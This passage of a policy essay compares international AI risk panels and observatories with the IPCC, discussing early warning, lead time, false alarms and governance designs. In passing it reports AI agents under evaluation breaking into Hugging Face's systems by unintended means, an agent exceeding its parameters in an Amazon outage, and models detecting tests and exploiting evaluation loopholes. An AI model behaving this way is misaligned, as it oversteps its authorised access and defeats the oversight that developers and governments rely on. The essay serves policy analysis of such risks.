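# International scientific panels and observatories for AI risk

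## What scientific panels, observatories and warnings are

In international policy, a scientific panel is a group of experts who read the research on a subject and report to governments on what it shows. An observatory continuously collects and publishes data, such as incident records or measurements, on one subject. Since 2023, governments and researchers have set up both for artificial intelligence. The two main panels are the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), whose 40 members the UN General Assembly appointed.

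Some of these bodies may turn out to be early warning systems for AI. But reading research, watching events and raising an alarm are different jobs, and a body can do the first two well and still fail at the third.

### Assessment, monitoring and alarm

A scientific assessment is a structured judgement by experts of what existing research shows, written for decision-makers. The 2026 edition of the Safety Report, for example, separates what researchers know about general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do a wide variety of tasks, from what they don't (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). On cyberattacks, it says that an AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, but that it remains uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from such help. The report was released in February 2026 and drew on evidence published before December 2025.

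An observatory monitors events continuously. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology each maintain a database of AI incidents. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists these databases among the ways to track AI systems after release. A hundred similar entries in a month might show that something has changed, whereas a single entry shows only that something went wrong once. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a proposal for an international body to watch for AI systems slipping out of human control, recommends a more demanding standard, with monitors continuously tracking what highly capable systems are doing, identifying deviations from authorised behaviour, and sharing them before the situation becomes irreversible.

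Raising an alarm means warning that a specific harm may be coming, early enough for someone to act. The UN Panel issued a borderline example on 21 September 2026. That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release for its first short brief, reports the experts' conclusion that stopping this incident gave no assurance that humans could reliably keep agents under control, particularly as they became more capable. The UN's news service called this a warning in Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). It just qualifies, because it names a harm and came before the severe form of that harm. But the press release also states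 that the brief does not predict severe loss of control, and it gives no date or probability.

People often use the word "warning" more loosely than this. The web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* presents the finding that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities as its central warning. The finding may well be true and important, but it names no particular harm that anyone could prevent, so by the definition here it is an assessment.

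According to *Signals in the Noise*, an organisation that combines monitoring with incident response (the coordinated action that follows a confirmed event) may do neither well. Combining assessment with warning seems likely to cause a similar problem. A good assessment takes time because it needs wide review, full coverage and patience with conflicting studies, while a warning has to go out quickly.

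### Lead time, misses and false alarms

Lead time is the time between a warning and the harm it concerns. The lead time needed depends on who has to act. Bengio and colleagues note that major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. A six-month warning is therefore of little use to a parliament starting from nothing, but it could be very useful to a company deciding whether to release a model next week.

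A warning system can fail through a miss, in which a harm occurs without warning, or a false alarm, in which the harm it warned of does not occur. With a fixed amount of evidence, reducing misses usually produces more false alarms, and vice versa.

The staff of an observatory that collects reports of AI agents exceeding their instructions have to decide how serious a report must be before they alert governments. If they set the threshold high, they will miss small events, including those that come before large ones. *Signals in the Noise* gives the example of an outage involving Kiro, an AI tool from Amazon's cloud business, in which an authorised agent went beyond its intended parameters. Monitors who looked only for catastrophes would overlook it. If the staff set the threshold low enough to include such an outage, they will also send alerts about many outages that lead to nothing worse,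 and officials who receive too many of these may stop reading them.

Waiting for confirmation has the same effect as raising the threshold for a warning. Each extra week of checking eliminates some false alarms but shortens the lead time by a week, and a warning that arrives after the harm counts as a miss. Better evidence can reduce both kinds of error by helping staff tell dangerous deviations from harmless ones more reliably.

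The threshold for issuing a warning should depend on how much harm each kind of error does. If a missed warning means a catastrophe and a false alarm means a product ships a month late, many false alarms are worth tolerating. But false alarms can also lead governments to pass bad laws, which are hard to repeal.

Even counting the errors is hard. When people act on a warning and prevent the harm, the warning looks afterwards like a false alarm. The count also depends on how the harm is defined. Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. In February 2026 they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose such risks, though they were improving in relevant areas. People stopped the Hugging Face breach that followed, so the February judgment arguably still holds. The UN Panel uses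 a broader definition, under which control is already lost once people can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. Under that definition, the February judgment looks much more doubtful. Anyone counting a panel's misses therefore has to settle the definition beforehand.

### The evidence dilemma

The Safety Report calls the resulting problem for policymakers the evidence dilemma. Acting early means acting on weak evidence, while waiting for strong evidence may mean acting too late. Bengio and colleagues write that policymakers who move too early may entrench measures that don't work or that do harm, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. An earlier wording, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes, put the risk of waiting more strongly: if capabilities leapt suddenly, waiting could "even make mitigation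 impossible".

In its July 2026 report, the UN Panel describes the dilemma in nearly the same terms. Policymakers need evidence to decide well, but it may arrive too late to use. The Panel's agreement adds little independent support, because it cites the Safety Report for the point and Bengio both chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel. The idea still seems fairly sound on its merits, because it is close to a restatement of the trade-off between misses and false alarms.

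The dilemma does not settle whether governments should act early or wait. When the report came out, Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, saying that "the cost of waiting is rising" and urging leaders to act without delay. That is a reasonable view, but it needs a further premise about how bad early mistakes would be. Somebody who thinks hasty AI laws are very harmful could accept the dilemma and conclude that governments should wait.

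The UN Panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" because evidence could be gathered sooner through harder tests in realistic environments, research into what goes on inside AI models, and continuous measurement of systems after release. These methods would shorten the time a policymaker faces the awkward choice, but the policymaker would still face it until the evidence arrived.

### Why AI is a hard case

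Other fields face the same dilemma, but several features of AI make it worse, most obviously its speed. Bengio and colleagues write that the best systems improve significantly from month to month. The UN Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. The Panel plans its next annual report for a meeting in May 2027, ten months after the last one. At that pace, the tasks would become 2.7 to 5.7 times as long between the two reports. A finding about what AI agents cannot do could easily be out of date before the next report is ready. When Bengio and his two lead writers, Clare and Prunkl, began publishing short updates between editions, they wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the field moves far too fast for a single annual report.

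Private firms hold much of the evidence about AI risk. They produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, according to the UN Panel. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems arose and how it did on internal tests, but Bengio and colleagues point out that much of this never becomes public. Leading companies also run internal systems more capable than anything they sell. The UN Panel says government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The United States has no general federal requirement that would fill this gap. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a proposal for an early warning system, notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models, has no mandate to require incident reports.

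An observatory that tested only released models would have missed the main model behind the Hugging Face breach. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reported that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an unusually automated attack, and had gone to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that an internal-only research model drove most of the activity. Even with full access, OpenAI's staff at first understood the episode mainly as a security issue, and only later traced it to misaligned behaviour, meaning that the models had pursued their tasks by means their developers did not intend.

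The tests are also becoming less trustworthy. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often tell tests apart from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

The last difficulty is that there have been no AI catastrophes to calibrate warnings against. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain can check, over hundreds of such days, whether it rained on about 70% of them. Without a similar record for AI, no one knows how often a given warning sign is followed by disaster. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for some risks consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. The UN Panel says studies show AI lowering the expertise a person would need to engineer a pandemic, but the actual extent of the risk remains poorly understood.

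Years of AI use without a catastrophe are some evidence that the risk is low. But the worry is about more capable systems, and the past record becomes a weaker guide with each new generation. Smaller incidents are probably the best available substitute for a record of catastrophes, provided that somebody outside the company hears about them.

### The bodies so far

The incident databases run continuously and have no editions. The panels have a short history:

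- November 2023: Governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, give the mandate for what becomes the Safety Report.
- January 2025: Bengio's team publishes the first Safety Report.
- 26 August 2025: The UN General Assembly creates the UN Panel.
- 15 October 2025: The Safety Report team issues its first Key Update, a short report between full editions.
- 25 November 2025: Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) issue the second Key Update.
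- 3 February 2026: The second full Safety Report appears, with an announcement in PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).
- 1 July 2026: The UN Panel publishes its preliminary report.
- 21 September 2026: The UN Panel publishes its first thematic brief, a short report on one issue.

Both panels depend on experts agreeing, though their procedures differ. A government can dismiss one worried researcher more easily than 40 experts from every region of the world. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) liked the idea of an AI counterpart to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which combines many independent models and gives governments a central view. But agreement takes time, and the paper also cautions that AI developers have strong commercial and geopolitical incentives to present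 their systems' risks conservatively.

The question is whether bodies that work by expert agreement can warn in time or mainly produce slower but authoritative summaries. Answering it requires knowing when the evidence first existed, when outsiders could see it, when the panel reported it, and when the harm occurred.

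## The climate panel as a model and the designs proposed for AI

Most people who have proposed an international panel on AI had the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in mind. Governments founded it in 1988, and 195 now take part. Its authors review published climate research and report the overall findings to governments, but the IPCC does no research of its own. The AI proposals differ mainly in how much of the IPCC's procedure they keep.

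### How the IPCC writes a report

In each cycle, one working group writes a long report on the physical science, a second on impacts and adaptation, and a third on mitigation, which mostly means cutting emissions. A shorter synthesis report then combines the three. All four reports follow rules that the IPCC (2013) last amended in October 2013.

Work on an IPCC report starts with a scoping meeting. Governments, observer organisations and the IPCC's elected officers nominate people to attend, the officers choose among them, and the participants draft an outline. Governments then meet to decide whether they want the report. If they do, they settle its scope and outline, and therefore the questions it will address, as well as its schedule and budget.

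Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, but the officers of the working group select them and can add other experts whose publications they know. The officers must look for a range of scientific views and regions, and each team should have at least one author from a developing country and normally two or more.

The authors write a first draft, mostly from peer-reviewed literature. They can use unpublished material only if they can justify it and reviewers can access it. They use calibrated language, meaning fixed words for degrees of likelihood or confidence, such as "likely" for a probability of at least 66%. When scientists hold competing views that have real support, the authors must set out those views and the arguments for them.

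Outside experts then comment on the first draft, normally for eight weeks and for at least six. The authors revise it, and both experts and governments comment on the second draft for at least eight weeks. Meanwhile, the heads of the working group draft the Summary for Policymakers, which is probably the only part most ministers will see. Governments submit written comments on the summary in an extra round.

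The last step is line-by-line approval of the summary. Government delegates go through it with the authors and must agree to each sentence before the IPCC can publish it. The authors attend to make sure that no change contradicts the full report, and can object to wording that the chapters don't support. But a delegation that dislikes a well-supported sentence can hold out until it is softened or dropped. Governments don't debate the text of the full report. They only "accept" it, which means they agree that it is comprehensive, objective and balanced.

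### A cycle of six or seven years

Compulsory waiting under this procedure accounts for little of the six or seven years that a full cycle now takes. The two main reviews can together take as little as 14 weeks, and the rules allow five to seven working days for governments to approve a synthesis report.

Each IPCC assessment cycle has taken longer than the one before, according to the dates in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the dispute over the next reports. The first lasted 21 months, from November 1988 to August 1990. The second took nearly four years, the fourth more than five and a half, and the sixth almost seven and a half, ending in March 2023. IPCC documents attribute the length of the sixth to the pandemic and an unprecedented number of reports. That explanation is reasonable, but the cycles were already getting longer. The IPCC seems to have slowed down over time, and an AI panel that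 starts out quick may do the same.

The IPCC can work faster when governments ask it to. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015, they invited the IPCC to write a special report on global warming of 1.5°C. They approved the report on 6 October 2018 in Incheon, South Korea. The IPCC (2018) announced that 91 authors and review editors from 40 countries had prepared the report, which cited more than 6,000 references. IISD, a research institute that follows environmental negotiations, put the number of review comments at 42,001.

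Even a report that governments had requested on a single urgent topic took two years and ten months. At the doubling rates the UN Panel cites for AI, the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete would grow by a factor of 29 to 360 in that time.

The rulebook does provide for a quicker format, the technical paper, which needs only two four-week rounds of review and no government approval. But a technical paper may draw only on existing IPCC reports and the studies and models behind them. It can restate old findings for a new purpose, but it would be of little use for warning of something new.

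In the current cycle, the seventh, governments have failed at six meetings in a row since 2024 to agree on when the three working-group reports should come out. They disagree about whether to finish all three in time for the second global stocktake, a review of progress on climate change that the Paris Agreement requires every five years. It ends in November 2028. *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) reports that many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want the reports finished by then. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted.

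Jim Skea, who chairs the IPCC, suspended October's meeting in Addis Ababa without a decision on the timetable for the panel's reports. Four options remained, according to Bomzan's *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (2026). Two would finish all the reports by October 2028, and two would leave the mitigation report until February or July 2029. Skea had said in April that publication by the end of 2028 would be possible only if governments chose a timetable before the end of 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October meeting. Governments will miss that deadline, because an online session on 4 December agreed a budget for 2027 but left the timetable for a meeting in Singapore in March (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026).

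Some arguments for going slower are reasonable. Patricia Nying'uro, who represents Kenya at the IPCC, has argued that researchers in developing countries need more time to complete and publish studies before the cut-off. Small ministries also find it harder than large ones to review three huge documents at overlapping times. Kari de Pryck, a lecturer in environmental sciences at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction", but accepted that the points about inclusion were legitimate.

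The scientists have kept drafting throughout. But governments that own a report also control its release date, and a handful of them can delay it for reasons unrelated to the science. Under the same arrangement, a government could delay an AI report that it expected to embarrass its leading companies.

### What governments gain and what it costs

The main reason to involve governments in approval is that it ties them to the findings. In its factsheet on the procedure, the IPCC (2024) describes government endorsement as "underpinning the report's authority". Mach, Freeman and colleagues, who analysed how the summaries change during government review, write that approval gives scientists and governments joint ownership of the knowledge.

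Approving a sentence in an IPCC report commits a government politically rather than legally. The government doesn't have to cut its emissions, but it can't easily call the sentence alarmist at the next negotiation. Bill Hare, who heads the research group Climate Analytics, told Carbon Brief that IPCC authors attended the workshops of the first global stocktake and pushed back on countries' arguments. He said they could hold everyone to the finding that national pledges fell well short of the 1.5°C goal.

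Matti Goldberg, a former UN climate official, expects less from it. He thinks having the reports in time would put governments under much more pressure in the stocktake but wouldn't change their "fundamental calculations of interest". That seems about right. Approval helps by making it harder for a government to deny a finding, but a government can admit a problem and still do little about it.

Part of the burden on governments is staff time. The climate panel's meeting in Hangzhou in February 2025 ended more than 30 hours late, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025), and still produced no timetable. Long meetings are presumably harder for delegations of two or three people than for delegations of twenty.

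Governments also change the wording of IPCC summaries. Delegates from 195 countries spent a week on the summary of the 2023 synthesis report. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that major emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, weakened its message. Mach and colleagues, who studied many more revisions, found that government review and approval usually make the summaries longer. Some of the added text probably clarifies things, but a longer summary with more qualifications conveys a warning poorly even if every qualification is true, and critics have accused the IPCC of being too optimistic for the sake of compromise.

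### Looser versions for biodiversity and ozone

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) offers an alternative to the IPCC's way of involving governments. Its structure is similar, with governments scoping each assessment and approving its summary. But according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), governments typically scrutinise the text less closely, and IPBES sets up and dissolves working groups as it needs them. IPBES assessments take about three years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments can therefore endorse a summary in roughly half the time the IPCC takes.

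The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out ozone-depleting chemicals, has panels that work more independently of governments than the climate panel does. Its scientific panel reports at least every four years, and the scientists decide the final text themselves. They probably don't need governments to approve it line by line because the treaty already gives the assessments authority. Governments have agreed to act, and they use the assessments to decide how to adjust the controls. AI has no comparable treaty, so an AI panel modeled on the ozone panels would need another source of authority.

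### Five designs for AI

Five designs for an AI counterpart to the climate panel appeared between July 2023 and May 2025. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) outlined an intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI that would build expert agreement on the opportunities and risks of advanced systems. Staff from Google DeepMind and OpenAI helped write the paper, as did Bengio, who later chaired the Safety Report.

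In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt called for an International Panel on AI Safety in a Financial Times article, *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023). Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind, and Schmidt was a former chief executive of Google. Eight days later, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) set out the panel's design principles. Its seven signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

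In August 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published the paper by Pouget and colleagues, who concluded that no single body could do everything people wanted and recommended two reports instead. A month later the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group that the Secretary-General had set up in 2023, recommended an international scientific panel in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The last of the five, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), came from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative while countries were negotiating the terms of that panel. It proposed a fairly detailed constitution for the panel.

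| Design | Members | Frequency | Powers | Access to companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI (July 2023) | Governments, with mostly scientists in the working groups | Not specified | None over companies; builds agreement | Recruits experts from the cutting edge; no fixed channel |
| International Panel on AI Safety (October 2023) | Scientists from many countries | "Regularly" | None; stays out of regulation and policymaking | Companies report voluntarily and keep their secrets protected; public information otherwise |
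| Two linked reports (August 2024) | UN report: governments and scientists together. Risk report: independent scientists | UN report: every few years. Risk report: yearly | None over companies; governments help write the UN report | Authors seek company data and check it for bias |
| UN advisory body's panel (September 2024) | Experts serving in a personal capacity | Yearly, with quarterly digests and ad hoc reports | None over companies | No duty on companies to report |
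| Oxford plan (May 2025) | Council of 40 states, committee of 15–20 experts, four working groups of 15–20 | Yearly report; working groups every six months; ad hoc reports | States can amend the yearly report by two-thirds vote | Industry council meets at least three times a year |

The designs disagree most about the role of governments. Suleyman and Schmidt wanted computer scientists and researchers to run the panel rather than political appointees or diplomats. Ho and colleagues accepted an intergovernmental body but wanted a clear buffer between its experts and the officials pursuing their countries' interests. They also saw a problem with letting governments nominate the experts, as the IPCC does. Climate nominees come from a mature discipline, which limits how far a government can influence the result, but AI risk has no such discipline. Ho and colleagues found experts divided even over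 whether advanced AI could cause human extinction, so a government could presumably find a well-qualified nominee to support almost any position.

Pouget and colleagues proposed two separate reports to deal with the disagreement. The UN would run a broad report on AI's benefits and risks, which governments and scientists would write together. A second body, led by scientists, would report every year on the risks of advanced AI alone. If one organisation tried to do both, the broad topics and many governments would slow the risk report down, while a purely technical UN report would lose the political support that only the UN can gather. Pouget and colleagues suggested three possible hosts for the risk report: the network of government AI safety institutes, the OECD or the International Science Council.

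The Oxford plan kept governments involved but removed the individual veto. Under the IPCC's procedure, one determined delegation can hold up a sentence. Under the Oxford plan, the experts' draft would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it, which means 27 votes if all 40 states vote. A council member that disagreed with the text could only add a footnote of dissent. The council would also have to approve the whole report by two-thirds, so 14 states acting together could still block publication of the final version.

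The first two designs were vague about frequency. Suleyman and Schmidt wrote that their panel would have a long-term monitoring and "early-warning function", and they wanted it to estimate where models might be in three years. But they also wanted it to gather existing research as the IPCC does, and nothing in the IPCC's procedure resembles an early warning system. Their questions (which models exist, what they can do, and who is deploying them) are closer to the work of an observatory, which could well be useful but would need a different design.

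The UN advisory body allowed for ad hoc reports on new risks, which a panel could at least use to issue warnings. The Oxford plan went further. Its four working groups, one on capabilities and risks, would each report every six months and could also write ad hoc reports in less time. They could publish these as preliminary drafts as soon as the group approved them, before the expert committee had finished with them and without a vote by the states. Morse and colleagues also wanted every credible position included, so that a group could publish without first winning over its doubters. Of the five designs, this one looks best suited to issuing warnings. Its weakness is that each group would aim for consensus among 15 to 20 part-time experts, many with full-time jobs elsewhere.

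None of the designs gave its panel any power over AI companies. Ho and colleagues assigned standards and the monitoring of compliance to a separate organisation, and Suleyman and colleagues wanted to avoid regulatory power altogether, so that companies and governments would trust the panel. A company might well tell a discreet scientific body things that it wouldn't tell a regulator that could fine it. The signatures of Suleyman and Amodei, who both ran AI companies at the time, suggest that some firms were willing in principle, though people who run AI companies also have an obvious interest in an overseer without powers.

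Suleyman and Schmidt proposed that if a company declined to cooperate, the panel would still collect all publicly available information. That would be fine for a survey of released products, but it would have been little help with the internal-only model behind most of the activity in the Hugging Face breach.

The Oxford plan tried to gain access to private knowledge by involving people from industry. It barred current employees of companies and governments from the main expert committee, but allowed up to three members with ties to industry or civil society in each working group and added an industry council. Morse and colleagues thought that industry professionals would share more if the meetings were regular. Perhaps they would, but their companies would still decide what they could say and would have the least reason to disclose the most important findings.

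### How far the analogy holds

When governments founded the IPCC, climate science already had decades of public measurements. Scientists have measured carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii since 1958, and the results are public. Oil companies have kept some of their own research private, but scientists can measure the climate without their cooperation. AI companies own the systems that outsiders want to measure, and Pouget and colleagues warn that competition and legal worries could bias the data that firms choose to share.

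Climate science also changes much more slowly than AI. A finding about how much the planet warms for a given rise in carbon dioxide will usually still be worth reading seven years later, so the IPCC can rely on peer review. Pouget and colleagues point out that AI researchers often publish important work outside peer review because the field moves so fast. An AI panel therefore has to check more of its sources itself.

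An AI panel may also have too little research to summarise. In 2023, Ho and colleagues reported that a recent IPCC assessment involved 234 scientists from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers, and contrasted this with the relative lack of research on advanced AI risks. More research has been published since, but a panel that mainly summarises literature still depends on others to produce it. Ho and colleagues suggested that their commission could make up for the shortage by holding conferences and publishing research agendas, which would help over some years but not in an emergency. They concluded that the commission was worthwhile in most circumstances but might fail to build agreement, and that the pace of change might call for nimbler panels with less formal authority.

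Geopolitics further weakens the comparison with climate. Governments regard advanced AI as a strategic asset, whereas even in bitter climate negotiations they don't generally treat a better estimate of sea-level rise as a military secret. Pouget and colleagues describe AI's effects as harder to measure than those of climate change and more entangled in national strategic interests.

Defenders of the IPCC model mostly grant these points. They reply that an AI panel should copy the IPCC's legitimacy but need not follow its timetable. Pouget and colleagues recommended that the UN follow the IPCC even though they expected the result to be slow, because they valued the consensus-building process itself. The officials who take part also work on AI in other international talks and in their own governments, and they would carry the findings into that work. The separate yearly report would meet the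 need for speed. Morse and colleagues thought one body could achieve both legitimacy and speed, with a two-thirds vote and a yearly cycle.

The IPCC's rules partly support this reply. If the compulsory reviews take 14 weeks and an approval session takes about a week, government approval doesn't by itself require a seven-year cycle. A panel with a narrow topic and a short report could probably complete the whole procedure in a year.

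But legitimacy and delay are harder to separate than the defenders suggest. The IPCC's findings bind governments politically because each government could object and in the end agreed. The same right to object lets a few governments stall. Majority voting would avoid the stalling but make the findings less binding, since a government that lost the vote has not agreed to them and may have its dissent recorded in a footnote. A panel several times faster than the IPCC is therefore unlikely to have its full authority. The Oxford plan accepts this tradeoff, which seems sensible for AI.

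Even the fast version of the IPCC process is too slow for warnings. The UN Panel published its brief on loss of control less than ten weeks after Hugging Face announced the breach. Under the IPCC's minimum periods, the Panel would still have been collecting review comments. The parts of the IPCC model that carry over to AI are therefore useful mainly for assessments, which governments consult over months and years and may want to dispute. People need to believe a warning quickly, and they can do that without having agreed to each sentence.

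### What governments adopted

The UN advisory body's recommendation progressed further than the other proposals. The Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted in 2024, included both the scientific panel and a series of global dialogues on AI, according to Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025). Costa Rica and Spain then led what Global Observatory calls an arduous negotiation over the terms, and the General Assembly created the UN Panel in August 2025.

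The Panel retains several features of the proposed designs. Its members serve as individuals, and like the IPCC, it may inform policy but not prescribe it. It reports every year and can publish thematic briefs in between, which resemble the ad hoc reports in the advisory body's and Oxford's designs. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that these briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. This is a drawback when a brief serves as an assessment, but more or less unavoidable when its purpose is to warn.

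The UN Panel lacks the parts of the IPCC that involve governments most, a council of states and line-by-line approval. Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, reports in a Council on Foreign Relations article that the bloc wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the Panel's administration, and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Almost everyone wanted independence from big technology companies, but four of the Panel's 40 members work mainly for such companies. The IPCC and IPBES each have a plenary of member states that sets the rules, whereas governments couldn't agree on detailed principles for the UN Panel and passed what Oweke calls a vague resolution.

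The outcome looks a little like the pair of reports that Pouget and colleagues recommended, since the UN Panel now works alongside the Safety Report. But they wanted the UN to produce the slower report, which governments would help write and feel bound by. Instead, both panels report yearly, and experts write both reports. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a scientist-led process at the UN might dilute the material on AI risk and lack the legitimacy that government involvement brings. The first worry looks weaker since the September brief, which dealt with loss of control quite directly. The second still stands because no government has agreed to the UN Panel's findings sentence by sentence, so any government can ignore them without contradicting itself.

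## How the International AI Safety Report is written

Governments nominate advisers who comment on drafts of the Safety Report, but they don't approve it sentence by sentence. The chair, Yoshua Bengio, has the final say on the text. When the project launched in February 2024, a UK government press release said its guiding principles were inspired by the IPCC and similar bodies. The Safety Report and the IPCC share aims such as comprehensiveness and objectivity, but they have very different rules about who controls the wording.

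### Who decides what

The UK hosted the Bletchley summit and commissioned Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, to lead the work. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules, which make Bengio responsible for the whole report and allow nearly everyone else only to advise him.

| Group | Who chooses the members | Work | Power over the text |
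|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | The UK commissioned Bengio | Oversees the whole report | Final decision on scope, writers and wording |
| Writing team (over 30 people in 2026) | Chair | Reviews the research and drafts the chapters | Writes the text, under the chair |
| Senior advisers | Chair | Guide the writers and review drafts | Advice |
| Secretariat | Staff of the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec | Runs the process, collects comments and coordinates edits | Advice |
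| Expert Advisory Panel | About 30 governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN | Comments on scope and drafts | Advice, and the right to have a dissent noted |

The Expert Advisory Panel includes many government officials. The July 2025 membership list on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page includes Canada's chief science adviser, France's national coordinator for AI and a deputy general counsel at the US Department of Commerce. Japan nominated a Sony executive. Members are expected to promote the report's findings in their own countries.

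The panel meets at least twice while the writers are working on a report, and its members see a near-final version. Bengio and the secretariat have to seek consensus among the members, but if there is none, Bengio decides. A member who still disagrees can have that view noted in a footnote or an appendix. No member can strike out a sentence, pick the writers or hold up publication. A government that disliked a paragraph on cyberattacks would have to persuade Bengio that the paragraph was wrong, whereas at the IPCC it could withhold its agreement.

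The interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), includes a section called "Differing views" with two dissenting notes from one panel member, the Irish nominee Ciarán Seoighe. He found the report's general tone excessively negative. He worried that readers would think the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers would then take the report less seriously. He also wanted later versions to cover the effects of AI on education and democracy, and he called the lack of material on human rights assessments a significant omission.

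Neither of the two full editions lists a "Differing views" section in its contents. The writers may have resolved the later disagreements, or panel members may have decided that a note at the back wasn't worth the effort. A policymaker reading the full editions learns a good deal about scientific disagreements but very little about those between governments.

The secretariat may have more influence than its advisory role suggests, because it collates the panel's comments and coordinates the edits that follow. Some of its staff work for a British government institute, though Bengio has written that the UK agreed to give the scientists complete independence. The UK government (2025) describes the hosting arrangement as temporary, until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home. The 2026 edition lists the same two host institutions, so the countries apparently hadn't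 agreed on one by then.

### Five publications in 21 months

Bengio's team wrote the interim report in about six months, in time for the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Seventy-five experts contributed. In a closing note, Bengio acknowledged that because of the short schedule, the report omitted many important issues or covered them only briefly. Under the rules, a fuller version was due in the last quarter of 2024, but it came out on 29 January 2025, with 96 contributors.

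The report was already somewhat out of date when it was published. The writers had stopped work on 5 December 2024, and later that month OpenAI announced early test results for a new model, o3, which did much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. Bengio (2025) responded with a chair's note near the front of *International AI Safety Report*, writing that o3 had made a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, "including myself", had until recently thought out of reach.

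Bengio told readers that the trends behind o3 could have profound implications for AI risks, and that they should read the risk assessments knowing that AI had advanced since the writers finished them. He also said that nobody yet had evidence about o3's real-world effects, or information to confirm or rule out major new risks.

The note was honest and quick, and Bengio probably could not have added it in time if 30 governments had needed to agree on it. But he identified no specific harm in it, so it was a correction rather than a warning. He also left the risk chapters unchanged, so a minister's staff would have had to work out for themselves which conclusions o3 had weakened.

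The first Key Update came out nearly nine months later, on 15 October 2025. Bengio's team started these updates because a yearly report was too slow, and the figures in the first one support that decision. Bengio and colleagues reported that the best models now answered about 26% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, up from less than 5% for models from early 2024. On a set of mostly software tasks, the time horizon (how long a task takes a skilled human when a model succeeds at it 50% of the time) had grown from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year.

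The second Key Update, on 25 November, dealt with safeguards. Bengio and colleagues found that at least 12 companies had published frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models, more than double the number a year earlier. They also found that the safeguards were still fairly weak. Attackers who had ten tries at prompt injection, which uses inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards, still succeeded about half the time.

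The second full edition followed on 3 February 2026. It added forecasts of AI capabilities, which the team developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, and four OECD scenarios for 2030, ranging from stagnation to faster progress. These additions matter for early warning because a summary of published studies can only describe what has already happened. The new edition still came out about two months after its latest evidence, much like the first.

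The team published no Key Update for most of 2025, then two updates and a full edition within 16 weeks. The Australian government's *Second key update* (2025) page, which officials revised in June 2026, still lists the November document as the second of two. No further Key Update seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and the team has apparently not announced a third edition. The series therefore has yet to cover the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. Updates are only useful as warnings if they are published in response to events, and in 2026 the UN Panel published one this way while the report team did not.

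### How the findings changed

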